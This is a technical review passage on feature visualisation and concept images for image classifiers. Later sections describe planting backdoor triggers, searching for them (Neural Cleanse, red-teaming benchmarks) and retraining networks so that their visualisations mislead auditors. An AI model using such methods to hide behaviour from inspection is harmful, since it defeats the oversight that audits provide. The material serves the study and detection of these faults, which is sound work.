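*Feature Accentuation* (2024) contains the closest published test on class images. The paper describes a method for altering a photograph to bring out what a network responds to. The test optimised a photograph of a junco, a small bird, toward each of four high-scoring classes. With the trained network, the photograph changed toward each chosen bird. With the upper layers randomised, it changed toward seemingly random targets, and as more layers were randomised, it stopped changing.

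The method passes because its pictures depend on the trained weights. But the test used only one photograph, and the unchanged images at the end are hard to interpret. The objective included a fixed-strength penalty for departing from the original, and the penalty came to dominate as the network's learned structure disappeared, so they don't show what the optimiser would have drawn without it. Frank-Wolfe would give a fuller answer because it takes full-sized steps however weak the gradient is.

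No published study appears to have applied the control to class images optimised from noise, whether sparse or dense. In MIT's tutorial, the standard network already serves as a partial control, since it shows that the optimiser doesn't produce jays on every network. Randomising only the last layer of the robust network would be a further test, because it would keep the earlier layers' smooth gradients but remove their learned connection to the class names. If the "jay" picture still had a blue wing, the wing would be weak evidence about the class. The control matters more for Jalwana and colleagues' masking and Satkiewicz and colleagues' modified backward pass, which intervene more heavily.

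A single pass or failure would not generalise to every model. *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (2019) applied the test to saliency maps made from optimised perturbations. As more layers of a VGG19 became random, the highlights first spread from the relevant object to other objects and textured areas, and then mostly vanished. But *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of such tests depends on the images and the task. Two common saliency methods passed when the task was redesigned so that the relevant object was known. A test on concept images would therefore need many classes and several noise images.

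### From a robust model to the one in use

Few deployed classifiers are adversarially trained, partly because the training lowers accuracy, so someone who probes a robust network often wants to know about a standard one. If both networks learned from the same photographs, a claim about the dataset, such as that its photographs contain cages, applies fully to both. A claim about what the robust network uses to recognise a class doesn't carry over, and its image only supplies a hypothesis to test on the standard network.

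A hypothesis drawn from one model's pictures can hold for another model. Boreiko and colleagues suspected from pictures made with robust networks that a watermark affected the Granny Smith class, then confirmed this by testing a standard ResNet-50 on photographs.

A feature's absence from a robust model's picture is much less informative. In the linear example, the robust model's picture shows only the wing, while a standard model with weights (1, 100) gets two-thirds of its usual margin from the texture. The accuracies Engstrom and colleagues report suggest that real networks also differ substantially. On at least 18% of the ImageNet test photographs, the standard ResNet-50 is right and the robust one is wrong. The robust network either lacks the features the standard network relies on in those photographs or gives them too little weight, and its concept images may well omit them.

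## Same model, different constraints

We can test how the optimisation settings affect a concept image by keeping the network fixed and changing the norm, the budget, the image prior or the starting image. If a feature appears under some of these settings and not others, it depends at least partly on the settings. Comparing different networks under one optimiser shows what the network contributes to the image.

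### Three norms on one network

Boreiko and colleagues compared the ℓ1, ℓ1.5 and ℓ2 norms on one robust ResNet-50. They wanted counterfactual images, which show what change to a photograph would make the classifier choose another label. They therefore started from a photograph x₀ instead of noise and looked for the image x that solves

maximise log P(x) subject to ‖x − x₀‖ₚ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1 for every value,

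where P is the probability of the target class. The ℓ1 images often contained isolated pixels in extreme colours, and the ℓ2 images changed the background along with the object.

The ℓ1.5 norm gives the strongest gradients more of the budget than ℓ2 does, but still leaves some for the weaker ones. Under Jaggi's formula, a Frank-Wolfe step with p = 1.5 changes each value in proportion to the square of its gradient. With the weights (3, −2, 1, 0) from the earlier linear example, the sizes of the changes are in the ratio 9:4:1, compared with 3:2:1 under ℓ2.

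No efficient way of projecting onto an ℓ1.5 ball is available, which is why Boreiko and colleagues used Frank-Wolfe. Their version, Auto-Frank-Wolfe, differs from MIT's in two ways. Each step finds the best point that satisfies both the budget and the pixel range, so a value that reaches 0 or 1 stops there and the rest of the budget goes to other values. The weight of each step is

γₖ = M / (2 + √k),

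where the algorithm adjusts M, which is at most 2, during the run. This weight shrinks slowly. At the last of 75 steps it can still be 0.19, while Jaggi's schedule gives 0.03, so late steps can change the picture much more. They ran 75 steps from each of five random starts. Against a range of fixed schedules, the method reached the highest average log-probability at 75 steps and the second highest at 25 and 125.

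Eighteen machine-learning researchers, who had not seen the images before, then judged 94 sets of three images, one per norm. They could apply any, all or none of three descriptions to each image.

| Norm and budget | Realistic | Adds meaningful features of the target class | Subtle but understandable |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1, 400 | 23.5% | 37.5% | 34.7% |
| ℓ1.5, 50 | 38.2% | 63.1% | 49.1% |
| ℓ2, 12 | 33.8% | 64.0% | 41.5% |

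The sparsest images did worst on all three measures. The gaps between ℓ1.5 and ℓ2 are less certain. Boreiko and colleagues report p-values of 0.02 for realism and 0.00005 for subtlety, but their two-sample binomial test treats every answer as independent, and answers from the same person or about the same image probably are not.

The ranking of the norms by Fréchet inception distance, where lower is better, depends on the network. Boreiko and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 to resist attacks in several norms, and on that network ℓ1.5 did best, averaging 14.8 against 15.5 for ℓ2 and 22.6 for ℓ1. Before the fine-tuning, when the network had trained only against ℓ2 attacks, ℓ2 did best, with 15.6 against 16.4 for ℓ1.5 and 27.6 for ℓ1. The best norm for probing may therefore depend on the norm used in training.

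The budgets are also hard to match. If every change covers the full pixel range, the ℓ1 budget allows 400 values to change, the ℓ1.5 budget about 354 and the ℓ2 budget 144. If every change covers a tenth of the range, the order reverses, with 4,000, about 11,200 and 14,400. Because no single conversion makes the budgets equal, the study compares three pairs of norm and budget rather than three norms. Boreiko and colleagues chose budgets that worked well for most images, and recommend letting the viewer vary the budget interactively. When they changed a photograph of a fig toward other fruits, the changes were subtle at an ℓ1.5 budget of 50 and more pronounced at larger ones. A change from "paddle" to "bearskin" failed under all three norms, which they attributed to the budget, so a feature may be missing only because the budget was too small to produce it.

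The ℓ1.5 images also helped Boreiko and colleagues find several spurious features. Besides the grids for white sharks and the text for Granny Smith apples, they found human features in images optimised toward "tench", a fish that anglers often hold up for the camera. The watermark they traced from the apple images also affected a much stronger network, EfficientNet-B7, which was trained with 300 million additional images. On ordinary test photographs, 90.3% of its "granny smith" predictions were correct, but this fell to 68.3% when they added the watermark. This drop is better evidence for the method than the ratings, because it was measured on photographs. It does not show that the ℓ1.5 norm was necessary, since Roberts and Tsiligkaridis had already produced what looks like a dive cage with ℓ2.

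### High scores from a few pixels

The ℓ1 ratings suggest that a sparse change can raise a score without adding anything a person recognises. Fooling images, which classifiers label confidently although people recognise nothing in them, are a much more extreme case. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) describes images that were classified with 99.99% confidence, but some still contained textures typical of the class.

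Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2020), in *Are DNNs fooled by extremely unrecognizable images?*, removed nearly everything that could carry a texture by altering only a few pixels of a single-colour image. They found the alterations with an evolutionary search that uses only the classifier's confidence. On a VGG16 trained on the 32 × 32 pictures of CIFAR-10, altering five pixels of a black image gave an average confidence of 99% in each of the ten classes. The unaltered black image had scored 0% for "plane".

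A two-class linear classifier shows how changing a few values can produce high confidence. Raising one value in a black image from 0 to 255 changes the gap between the two classes' scores by 255 times the difference between their weights for that value. A confidence of 90% needs a gap of ln 9, or about 2.2, so if the gap starts at zero, a single value with a weight difference of 0.009 is enough. The optimiser only has to find a few values with large weight differences, and they don't have to be next to each other.

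The background colour made a large difference. On a blue background, even altering 125 pixels left "car" at 0%, while a plain red image with no altered pixels scored 97% for "plane". Altering five pixels almost always failed on an ImageNet ResNet-50, though one grey image with ten altered pixels reached 91% for "centipede".

By December 2025, ImageNet networks had proved vulnerable too. *SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) started from a black image for each of the 1,000 classes and tried 50,000 random changes. Each change set one colour channel of one pixel to a value between 0 and 1, and was kept if it raised the target class's probability.

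| Network | Pixels changed (median) | Median confidence | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2.35% | 96.9% | 75.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 1.25% | 98.0% | 79.5% |
| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | 3.62% | 99.6% | 99.4% |

The lower means show that the procedure failed to reach high confidence for a sizeable minority of classes on the two convolutional networks. This rarely happened on the transformer. Gupta and colleagues also added a "fooling" class to each network and retrained its last layer to recognise such images. With three times as many attempts, the same procedure again reached median confidences above 97%.

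These finished images are about as sparse as a single step of MIT's optimiser, which keeps about 2.5% of the values. They also stay within the pixel range throughout, so their scores do not depend on intensities that a viewer cannot see. Yet they look like scattered dots, so sparsity alone cannot explain why the marks in a sparse "jay" picture form a wing. That arrangement must come from the network's gradient. Gupta and colleagues tested only standard networks, so their results do not show whether a robust one would assign the dots to the target class.

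Sparse changes to photographs work in much the same way. *SparseFool* (Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2018) treats the boundary between two classes as flat near the photograph. It changes the pixel value with the largest weight until the image crosses the boundary. If that value reaches its limit first, it moves on to the value with the next largest weight. If the real boundary curves away, it repeats this from the new image. It changed the label of all 4,000 ImageNet photographs tested on four networks, altering a median of 0.14% to 0.29% of the pixels. In a 224 × 224 image, 0.29% is about 146 pixels. Setting the same number of randomly chosen values to 0 or 255 changed the label in only 10% to 18% of cases, so the choice of pixels matters a lot.

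That choice is mostly specific to one network. In tests by Modas and colleagues, the altered photographs fooled a different network in 8% to 28% of cases. Some of the patterns still resembled the new class. On CIFAR-10, changes from "bird" to "plane" seemed to trace wings and a tail, and changes toward "deer" seemed to trace antlers. But Modas and colleagues knew the new labels when they saw these shapes, and a handful of dots can be interpreted in many ways.

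In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020), Carter, Jain and colleagues repeatedly masked the pixels in a photograph that the network's confidence depended on least, without inventing any pixel values. On ImageNet, Inception v3, a 2015 network, remained 90% confident with only 9.1% of the image left on average. For a pizza, the remaining pixels followed the plate and the table behind it, and for a giant panda they included bamboo.

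Carter and colleagues kept a selected 5% of each CIFAR-10 image. One type of ResNet-18 classified 94.8% of these fragments correctly, compared with 95.2% of whole images. When they kept a random 5% instead, its accuracy was only 10%, the same as guessing. Four people who tried to classify the selected fragments averaged 19.2%. A robust network also gave confident answers on fragments that made no sense to people, so robust training does not prevent this.

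Several different fragments of the same photograph may each be enough for the network to classify it, so success on one fragment does not show that the network ignores the other 95% of a whole image. Another ResNet-18, trained in the same way from a different random initialisation, correctly classified only 25.8% of the first one's fragments.

Carter and colleagues argue that the fragments still reflect real regularities in the dataset, because new networks trained only on fragments reached about 95% accuracy on test fragments. But the new networks could have learned to identify the class from the positions of the remaining pixels rather than from the image content, since the first network's predicted class determined which pixels were kept.

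Their results are still a serious difficulty for concept images. If a few scattered pixels are enough for a confident answer, people might be unable to read a faithful picture of what the network responds to, and a readable picture might leave out much of what matters. Carter and colleagues therefore warn that methods favouring human-looking explanations can mislead people into thinking a model works as intended.

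### Keeping every pixel in range

Sparse changes are usually large, so they are much more likely than dense ones to push pixel values outside the displayable range. Modas and colleagues found that an ℓ1 version of DeepFool, an earlier attack, fooled a VGG-16 on almost 100% of images by changing 0.037% of the pixels. After they clipped the images to the valid range, it succeeded on only 13%. Clipping inside the attack's loop did not help.

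Croce and Hein (2021) explain in *Mind the Box* why clipping is not enough. An attacker may use any image that satisfies both the ℓ1 budget and the pixel range. Earlier attacks first moved the image to the nearest point within the budget and then clipped it, so they could not reach some of the permitted images.

Suppose two pixel values are 0.9 and 0.5, the ℓ1 budget is 0.5, and a gradient step would raise the values by 1.0 and 0.3. Moving to the nearest point within the budget subtracts 0.5 from both changes, with a floor of zero, which leaves (0.5, 0). Clipping then cuts the first change to 0.1, because that value can only rise to 1. The resulting change of (0.1, 0) leaves four-fifths of the budget unused and the second value unchanged, although it had room to rise. Applying both limits together gives (0.1, 0.3).

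The pixel range also changes the best ℓ1 step. Without it, the whole budget goes to the value with the largest gradient. Croce and Hein prove that, with it, the best step pushes that value to the end of its range, then the value with the next largest gradient, and so on until the budget runs out. If the starting values are uniformly random, each has on average half the range to move in, so a budget of ε changes roughly 2ε values.

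Roberts and Tsiligkaridis introduced their cut-off because the exact ℓ1 step changes one value at a time. But the noise in MIT's tutorial is centred near the middle of the allowed range, so most values can move only about half the range before reaching a limit. With the tutorial's budget of 7,760, an exact first step that stayed within the range would therefore change about 15,500 values, which is 10% of the image and about four times as many as the tutorial's cut-off keeps. Enforcing the range during the run would have solved the problem without a cut-off, and the network would have scored the same picture that the viewer sees, although the pictures would probably be less sparse.

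### What stronger priors put into the picture

Unlike a norm constraint, stronger priors contain information about what photographs look like. The more they contain, the harder it is to tell which parts of a picture come from the classifier rather than the prior.

One way to limit this is to take the prior from the classifier itself. *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* alters a photograph just enough to change its label, while penalising changes to the activations in the network's intermediate layers. The penalty discourages changes that start small and grow as they pass through the network. The resulting changes to the image were concentrated on the object, although the method used an ℓ2 penalty on the pixels and no sparse norm. In a test on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, a box drawn around the strongest changes missed the labelled object in 43% of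 cases with the activation penalty, slightly less often than the 46% without it. Half of those photographs had also been used to select the layers. The changes also became more compact as the penalty covered more layers, so their extent partly reflects the number of layers chosen.

In Direct Ascent Synthesis, the method that Fort and Whitaker used to get volcanoes from CLIP, the prior comes from the way the image is built:

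I = ½ + ½ tanh(Σ resize(Pᵣ)),

where Pᵣ is a layer of r × r pixels and the sum runs from a single pixel up to 224 × 224. The tanh function keeps every value between 0 and 1, so the pixel range needs no separate treatment. The full-resolution layer could produce any image on its own, which means that the sum rules nothing out. It does change which images the optimiser reaches first. The gradient for one coarse pixel adds up the gradients of all the fine pixels beneath it. If 100 fine pixels agree, the coarse pixel gets a gradient 100 times as large as each of theirs, and if they disagree, most of it cancels. Broad, smooth shapes therefore grow much faster than speckle, whatever the model.

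Random shifts and added noise also push the image toward patterns that survive small changes. When Fort and Whitaker used these with three CLIP models but without the layers, the image had some structure but was not coherent. With the layers, the strength of detail varied across scales as it typically does in photographs.

Some of what appears in their published images comes from extra prompts. For one set they also optimised toward a phrase that included "ray tracing" and "volumetric lighting", so dramatic light in those pictures is weak evidence of what CLIP associates with the named subject. They also optimised away from "Optical Character Recognition", because CLIP otherwise tends to score images higher when the subject is spelled out in letters. Suppressing the letters makes the pictures more attractive but hides a property of the model that someone investigating what CLIP responds to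 would want to see.

MACO takes its prior from photographs. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, begin with the Fourier transform, which writes an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests fall. MACO fixes the magnitudes r at their average over ImageNet and optimises only the phases φ:

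x = F⁻¹(r · exp(iφ)),

where F⁻¹ turns the waves back into an image. Before the model contributes anything, the prior has already settled how much contrast the picture contains and how that contrast divides between broad shapes and fine detail. The phases decide where edges fall, so recognisable shapes still have to come largely from the model.

MACO's fixed magnitudes prevent it from producing some images. A regular row of bars across the whole image would put most of its strength into a few waves, but MACO's magnitudes are averaged over many photographs and have no such peaks. MACO therefore could not draw a full-width dive cage faithfully, however strongly the network responded to one. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that showing a spurious feature may require magnitudes unlike those of natural images. MACO also cannot produce a mostly blank image with a few marks, because every MACO image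 has the same total contrast.

Fel and colleagues also tested their method and the 2017 method of Olah and colleagues on FlexiViT, a vision transformer, removing parts of each method one after another. They measured the class score and how far the network's representations of the images were from its representations of photographs of the class.

| Method | Class score | Distance from photographs |
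|---|---|---|
| MACO | 5.12 | 572 |
| without its transparency mask | 5.05 | 618 |
| and without random crops | 8.18 | 680 |
| and without added noise | 11.7 | 707 |
| Olah and colleagues | 3.22 | 673 |
| without random transformations | 12.4 | 736 |

The images that scored highest were also the least like photographs. Most of the loss in score seems to come from the crops and noise, because MACO without them scores nearly as high as the older method without its transformations. Full MACO beats the full older method on both measures, so the trade-off is not strict. But the network does not necessarily give a clear picture an especially high score, so a comparison of two priors should report the score of each.

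Later methods have had the same difficulty. *VITAL* found in 2025 that MACO's high-resolution images were more readable but did not score better. *VITAL*'s prior contains more than MACO's, because the method matches the image's internal activations to those of real photographs. Before the optimiser raises the target's response, those photographs already supply typical combinations of features, which may include things that often appear with the object, such as water around a shark.

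Matching activations does not guarantee a recognisable picture either. Kumano and colleagues found that their five-pixel images had activations close to those of real photographs of the same class in VGG16's second-to-last layer. Given a photograph, they could also make a sparse image that nearly reproduced its activations in that layer. *VITAL* matches activations in several layers, which is much harder to do with a few pixels.

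The strongest priors are image generators. *DiG-IN* (2023) steers a diffusion model toward images that produce a chosen response in a classifier. The generator supplies whole objects, plausible lighting and likely surroundings before the classifier has any influence. Fel and colleagues consider it impossible to separate the generator's contribution from the classifier's in such images, but it would help to run the generator from the same starting noise without the classifier and see which features still appear.

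Zhou and colleagues argued in 2026 that hand-made penalties bring in bias from outside the model. Their sampling method replaces several such penalties with one clear requirement, that the image be close to natural images. But the method relies on an image generator, so it replaces the researcher's biases with those of the generator's training photographs.

### Different starts, different pictures

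The starting image can change the result even when the network, norm, budget and prior are fixed. Gupta and colleagues reached high confidence fastest from a black image, somewhat more slowly from a white one and least well from random pixels. Fort and Whitaker published four independent runs for each of two prompts, a volcanic eruption in Iceland and Cambridge on a winter night. All the volcanoes had plumes and all the Cambridge images had suitable buildings, but the layout and details differed. They also report that quality varies between runs and prompts, and that some CLIP models produced particularly poor images for no obvious reason.

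Picking the best run does not solve this, because the highest-scoring run may not be the clearest. This happened in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, the 2026 study that optimised images for a model of brain activity. A researcher who selects by score and one who selects by eye could therefore publish different pictures from the same set of runs. Keeping the highest-scoring of five runs at least follows a rule that does not depend on what the researcher hopes to see, but the other four pictures are still needed to judge how typical the chosen one is.

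### Testing which features survive

These results suggest a practical check for anyone who has found a feature, such as vertical bars, in one concept image:

1. Write down the feature before making any more images.
2. Repeat the optimisation with a sparse constraint, ℓ1.5 and ℓ2, keeping pixel values in range throughout. Use several budgets for each, and compare images that reach the same class score.
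3. Use at least 20 starting images for each setting and keep every result.
4. Repeat with two priors that work differently, such as a sum of resolutions and fixed Fourier magnitudes.
5. Run the same settings on unrelated classes. A feature that also appears there probably comes from the optimiser.
6. Have people who do not know the class record whether the feature is present, then paint it out and measure how far the score falls.

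If the feature appears in all 20 runs of one setting, its true rate under that setting is at least 86%, at the 95% confidence level. This bound applies only to new random starts, so the check varies norms and priors separately.

The bars in images optimised toward "white shark" have appeared under two different constraints. Roberts and Tsiligkaridis got them starting from noise with an ℓ2 constraint, and Boreiko and colleagues got them starting from photographs with an ℓ1.5 constraint. A method that uses an image generator produced a similar feature. The sparse images didn't have the bars, but the studies also differed in budget and, in some cases, in network, so we can't yet tell which difference explains their absence.

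Passing every step would make it unlikely that the bars are an accident of one optimiser, but it would not establish the use claim. All these procedures search for high-scoring images, and most of those images are far from any photograph. A network like B in the earlier toy example could therefore pass even though bars slightly lower its score on photographs.

Different priors based on photographs can also give the same result because they share a bias, for example if cages are common in all the photographs used to build them. Showing that the model uses cages still requires a test on real photographs with and without them.

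The network may still use a feature that fails the check. The sparse optimiser drops values that rank below its cut-off, a small budget may not be enough to draw a large object, and MACO cannot draw a regular grid. If the bars disappear only under MACO, the most likely reason is its fixed magnitudes, and the test on photographs is still worth running.

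## Models altered so that the right answer is known

There is no record of which features a "white shark" classifier uses, so nobody can check whether a concept image with bars in it is right. Researchers can make the right answer known by training a network to use a feature they chose. They add a mark, such as a small white square, to some of the training images and change those images' labels to a class of their choice. After training, the network classifies ordinary photographs almost as well as it would have otherwise, but it gives the chosen label to nearly any image with the square. Security researchers call this a backdoor or trojan, and the mark its trigger.

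The claim that the model uses the trigger is then true by construction, because the researchers have measured how often the trigger changes the label. Anyone who optimises an image toward the chosen class can check whether the square appears in it.

Other researchers have altered networks for the opposite purpose, to mislead viewers who trust the optimised images. They change what these images show while keeping the network's responses to photographs nearly the same.

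### Searching for the smallest trigger

The best-known method for finding planted triggers is also a sparse search. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse* (2019), looked for the smallest mark that makes a network give a chosen label to almost any image. The search adjusts a pattern Δ, which is as large as the image, and a mask m, which has one value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Applied to a photograph x, they give

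x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ.

Where the mask is 1, the pattern replaces the pixel, and where it is 0, the photograph shows through. For each class y, the optimiser solves

minimise over m and Δ the average of L(f(x′), y) + λ‖m‖₁,

where the average runs over a set of clean photographs. For a mask of zeros and ones, the ℓ1 norm is the number of covered pixels. The procedure adjusts λ as it runs, so that the mark changes the label of more than 99% of the photographs.

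MIT's ℓ1-q optimiser minimises the loss for a change of fixed size, while Neural Cleanse minimises the size of the change for a fixed success rate. Like Jalwana and colleagues' method, Neural Cleanse also needs one mark that works on many photographs, whereas the change that produces a concept image has to work on only one image.

Wang and colleagues repeat the search for every class and then look for a class whose mark is unusually small. They divide each mark's distance from the median size by 1.4826 times the median of those distances, and flag a class if its mark is smaller than the median and the result exceeds 2. Suppose seven classes need marks of 16, 80, 90, 100, 105, 110 and 120 pixels. The median is 100 and the median distance from it is 10. The first class is flagged because it scores 84/14.8, or 5.7, while the second scores only 1.3.

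The test was run on six networks with planted triggers, which recognised handwritten digits, traffic signs or faces. The planted class scored above 3 in all six, and no class in the clean versions reached the threshold of 2. The test also wrongly flagged 23 classes in a network with 1,283 faces. If the sizes followed a normal distribution, about 29 classes would cross the threshold by chance, though none did in that network's clean version.

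### Recovered triggers and planted ones

A method can find the right class without finding the right trigger. Wang and colleagues compared the sizes and positions of the planted and recovered marks.

| Network | Planted size (pixels) | Recovered size | Same position? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 16 | 12.0 | Yes |
| Traffic signs | 16 | 14.7 | Yes |
| YouTube faces | 25 | 22.8 | Yes |
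| Faces of public figures | 576 | 171.1 | Yes |
| Faces, large square | 3,481 | 311.2 | No |
| Faces, watermark | 3,598 | 574.2 | No |

In the first four networks, the recovered mark roughly resembled the planted square, with some pixels missing or the wrong colour. Wang and colleagues explain that the network may not have learned the exact shape, and that the ℓ1 penalty removes any pixel not needed for the label.

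The last two networks came from an attack that designs its trigger to excite particular internal units. In these networks, the recovered marks looked different from the planted ones and were less than a sixth of their size, but changed the label just as reliably. Wang and colleagues also tried to remove the large square's backdoor by switching off the units that the recovered mark excited most. With 30% of the units off, the recovered mark worked on only 10.1% of images, but the planted one still worked on 87.3%. So the search had found a real weakness that depended partly on different units. A concept image could be wrong in the same way, with a genuine score but a pattern that nobody put in the training data.

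A single search also misses triggers when there are several. Wang and colleagues planted nine white squares in different positions for one traffic sign, and one run recovered only one. With larger triggers, the mark for the planted class was no longer unusually small once the square covered more than about a fifth of a traffic-sign image.

Later work found more failures. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that the pattern recovered for some local triggers is scattered and much too large. *Pick your Poison* (2023) describes searches that stalled and missed the kind of patch the method was designed to find. It also shows a recovered mark that worked almost perfectly for a class nobody had poisoned.

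Small triggers can exist in models that nobody has tampered with. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports a very small trigger patch in a normally trained VGG16. In DenseNet-161, another normally trained image network, a different form of trigger made the network label every cat image tested as "bird". This fits the earlier finding that a few scattered pixels can be enough for a confident label. A compact mark is therefore weak evidence that someone planted it, and even weaker evidence that it corresponds to an object in the training photographs.

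All these searches also assume that the trigger is a fixed pattern of pixels. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, point out that such methods miss triggers that change the style of the whole image. Neural Cleanse is still a standard point of comparison, and *Poison-then-Hide* used it as one in November 2026.

### Can people recognise a planted trigger?

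Neural Cleanse compares numbers, whereas a concept image has to tell a person something. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested whether optimised pictures help people identify a trigger. They planted 12 triggers in an ImageNet ResNet-50, four of each type:

- Patches were small pictures pasted into a photograph. A smiley emoji, for example, made the network answer "bullfrog". They changed the label in 92% to 98% of test images.
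- Styles changed the look of the whole photograph. Giving a photograph the look of jaguar fur produced "vizsla", a breed of dog. These worked in 82% to 100% of cases.
- Natural features were objects already present in a photograph, such as a fork, which produced "cicada". These worked in only 31% to 43% of cases.

The network's accuracy on clean photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points. Half of the patches and styles worked on only one class of photograph. A strawberry, for instance, made the network output "goose" only when the photograph showed a red wolf.

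Casper and colleagues then ran nine tools on each trigger. Each tool made 100 pictures, and the researchers kept the ten with the best loss. They divided 1,000 people into ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw pictures from a different tool, and the tenth saw pictures from all nine. For each trigger, people chose among eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

| Tool | What it optimises | Result |
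|---|---|---|
| TABOR | A mask and pattern, as in Neural Cleanse, with more penalties | Among the worst |
| Class score, Fourier encoding | An image built from waves | Among the worst |
| Hidden units, Fourier encoding | The same, for units linked to the class | Among the worst |
| Class score, network encoding | An image drawn by a small network | Among the best |
| Hidden units, network encoding | The same, for units linked to the class | Worse than the class score |
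| Adversarial patch | A patch pasted into photographs | In between |
| Feature-level adversary, adjusted input | A patch from an image generator | Among the best |
| Feature-level adversary, retrained generator | A generator that produces many such patches | Among the best |
| SNAFUE | A search for real images that act like those patches | Among the best |

The best method had a success rate of 49%. If everyone who failed to recognise a trigger guessed at random, people recognised about 42% of the triggers. None of the tools worked for the four style triggers. If people were only guessing on those, the best method's success rate on the other eight was about 67%. The group that saw every tool's pictures did best overall, but not by a statistically significant margin.

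The most relevant comparison for concept probing is between the two class-score tools. Both optimised images toward the same classes on the same network and differed mainly in how they encoded the image, yet one was among the worst tools and the other among the best. The planted triggers were the same in both cases, so a viewer who saw no fork in the weaker tool's pictures would have been wrong to conclude that the network did not respond to forks.

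The benchmark was harder in one respect for the class-score tools, which start without a photograph. When a trigger depended on a particular class, as the strawberry did on red wolves, the patch-based tools worked on photographs from that class. The class-score tools would have had to draw something like a wolf as well as the strawberry. Sparse concept probing has the same disadvantage.

Casper and colleagues also tested 16 saliency methods as alternatives, and these did no better. Even on images that contained a trigger, most were little or no better than a simple edge detector at locating it.

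### The 2024 competition

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a public contest that the benchmark led to. Entrants had to beat the 49% record on the 12 known triggers, and could also try to identify four secret ones, all natural features. Jieun Yun's team set a new record by training an image generator to produce patches that fool the network. Five entries guessed the secret triggers.

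| Entry | Method | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen | SNAFUE | Yes | No | No | No |
| Tagade and Rumbelow | Optimised class images | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Moore and colleagues | Optimised patch, refined by an image generator | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nicolson | Ranked list of words | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yun and colleagues | Retrained image generator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

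The entry by Arush Tagade and Jessica Rumbelow is the closest to concept probing. They optimised pixels directly toward the class, using only some random shifts and rotations and light penalties on fine noise. They guessed three of the four triggers correctly. This is good evidence that such pictures can reveal a feature the network uses, since these triggers changed the label in only 18% to 40% of test images. However, the guesses came from the people who built the tool, not from independent viewers.

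They also found that the usual objective, maximising the class score, tended to produce pictures that showed the class's ordinary features and obscured the planted trigger. If a cicada adds 10 points to the "cicada" score and the trigger, a fork, adds 4, an optimiser with limited room will mostly draw cicadas. Tagade and Rumbelow therefore optimised the cosine similarity and rewarded variety among the pictures, but they report that the tendency was still visible. The teams led by Moore and Yun penalised patches that resembled the target class. The ℓ1-q method has no such penalty, so it may well draw the class convincingly and leave out the shortcut.

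Both entries with four correct answers compared the altered network with a clean one. Nicolson's method measures how sensitive a class is to each word in a list, using CLIP to translate the words into the network's activations. It then ranks the words by how much more sensitive the altered network is than an ordinary ImageNet network, without producing a picture. For the cicada class, this comparison removes the words normally associated with cicadas and leaves the fork. Someone who suspects that a network associates white sharks with cages usually has no otherwise identical network that was trained on sharks without cages.

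Across the benchmark and the competition, several methods helped people rediscover patches and natural features, but styles remained very difficult.

### How closely planted triggers resemble real shortcuts

Planted triggers may make these tools look better than they are. Networks tend to learn the triggers as strong associations, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that they may be much easier to find than ordinary faults. Most of the triggers are also compact objects, which suits a sparse optimiser. A fault such as relying on blue water or a blurred background would be closer to the style triggers, which no tool recovered.

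The natural features are a fairer test. For each one, Casper and colleagues relabelled about one image in 1,500, or roughly 800 of the 1.2 million training images. A typical ImageNet class has about 1,300 genuine photographs, so around 38% of the images labelled "cicada" contained a fork. The planted forks were therefore about as common as the feeders in the hummingbird photographs (30%) and much more common than the watermark in the Granny Smith apple photographs (7%).

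A fork is also easier to notice than a real shortcut because it has nothing to do with cicadas. A viewer could accept bars around a shark as part of the scene because they look like a diving cage. Participants knew from the multiple-choice format that there was a trigger, and its name was among the eight options. The surveys included no pictures from an unaltered network, which would have shown how often people see a trigger where none exists.

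Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, asked whether visualisations differ between normal and abnormally trained models, a question closer to ordinary use. Existing methods detected models that behaved very strangely but did poorly on subtler faults. They also often failed to identify the images that caused the abnormal behaviour, such as those with a spurious cue.

### Networks built to show a false picture

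Geirhos and colleagues used two methods to build networks whose optimised images were unrelated to their responses to photographs. The first, which they call a fooling circuit, works because optimisation starts from noise and never produces an image that looks much like a photograph. They added a small classifier that detects whether the input is a photograph or an image under optimisation. The circuit then passes on the original unit's response to photographs and a different unit's response to anything else. A unit that responds to feathers in photographs can therefore produce an optimised image of a doughnut, or of the Mona Lisa if someone stores that picture in the added part of the network.

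The small classifier was right 99.49% of the time. Geirhos and colleagues added such a circuit to every class in Inception-V1, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

Their other method needs no classifier. Optimised images usually activate a unit much more strongly than any photograph does, so they added units that stay inactive until the activation passes the highest level seen in photographs. When they did this in one layer of a ResNet-50, optimising for any of the 512 units produced nearly the same image, and the network's accuracy did not change.

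Both methods add parts to the network that an auditor who knows the standard design could notice. Later attacks avoid this by retraining the existing weights.

### Disguise by retraining

Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024), in *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, retrained networks to respond strongly to every image within a small distance of two chosen photographs. This attack, ProxPulse, changed both the optimised images of a layer's units and the photographs that activated those units most. AlexNet's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

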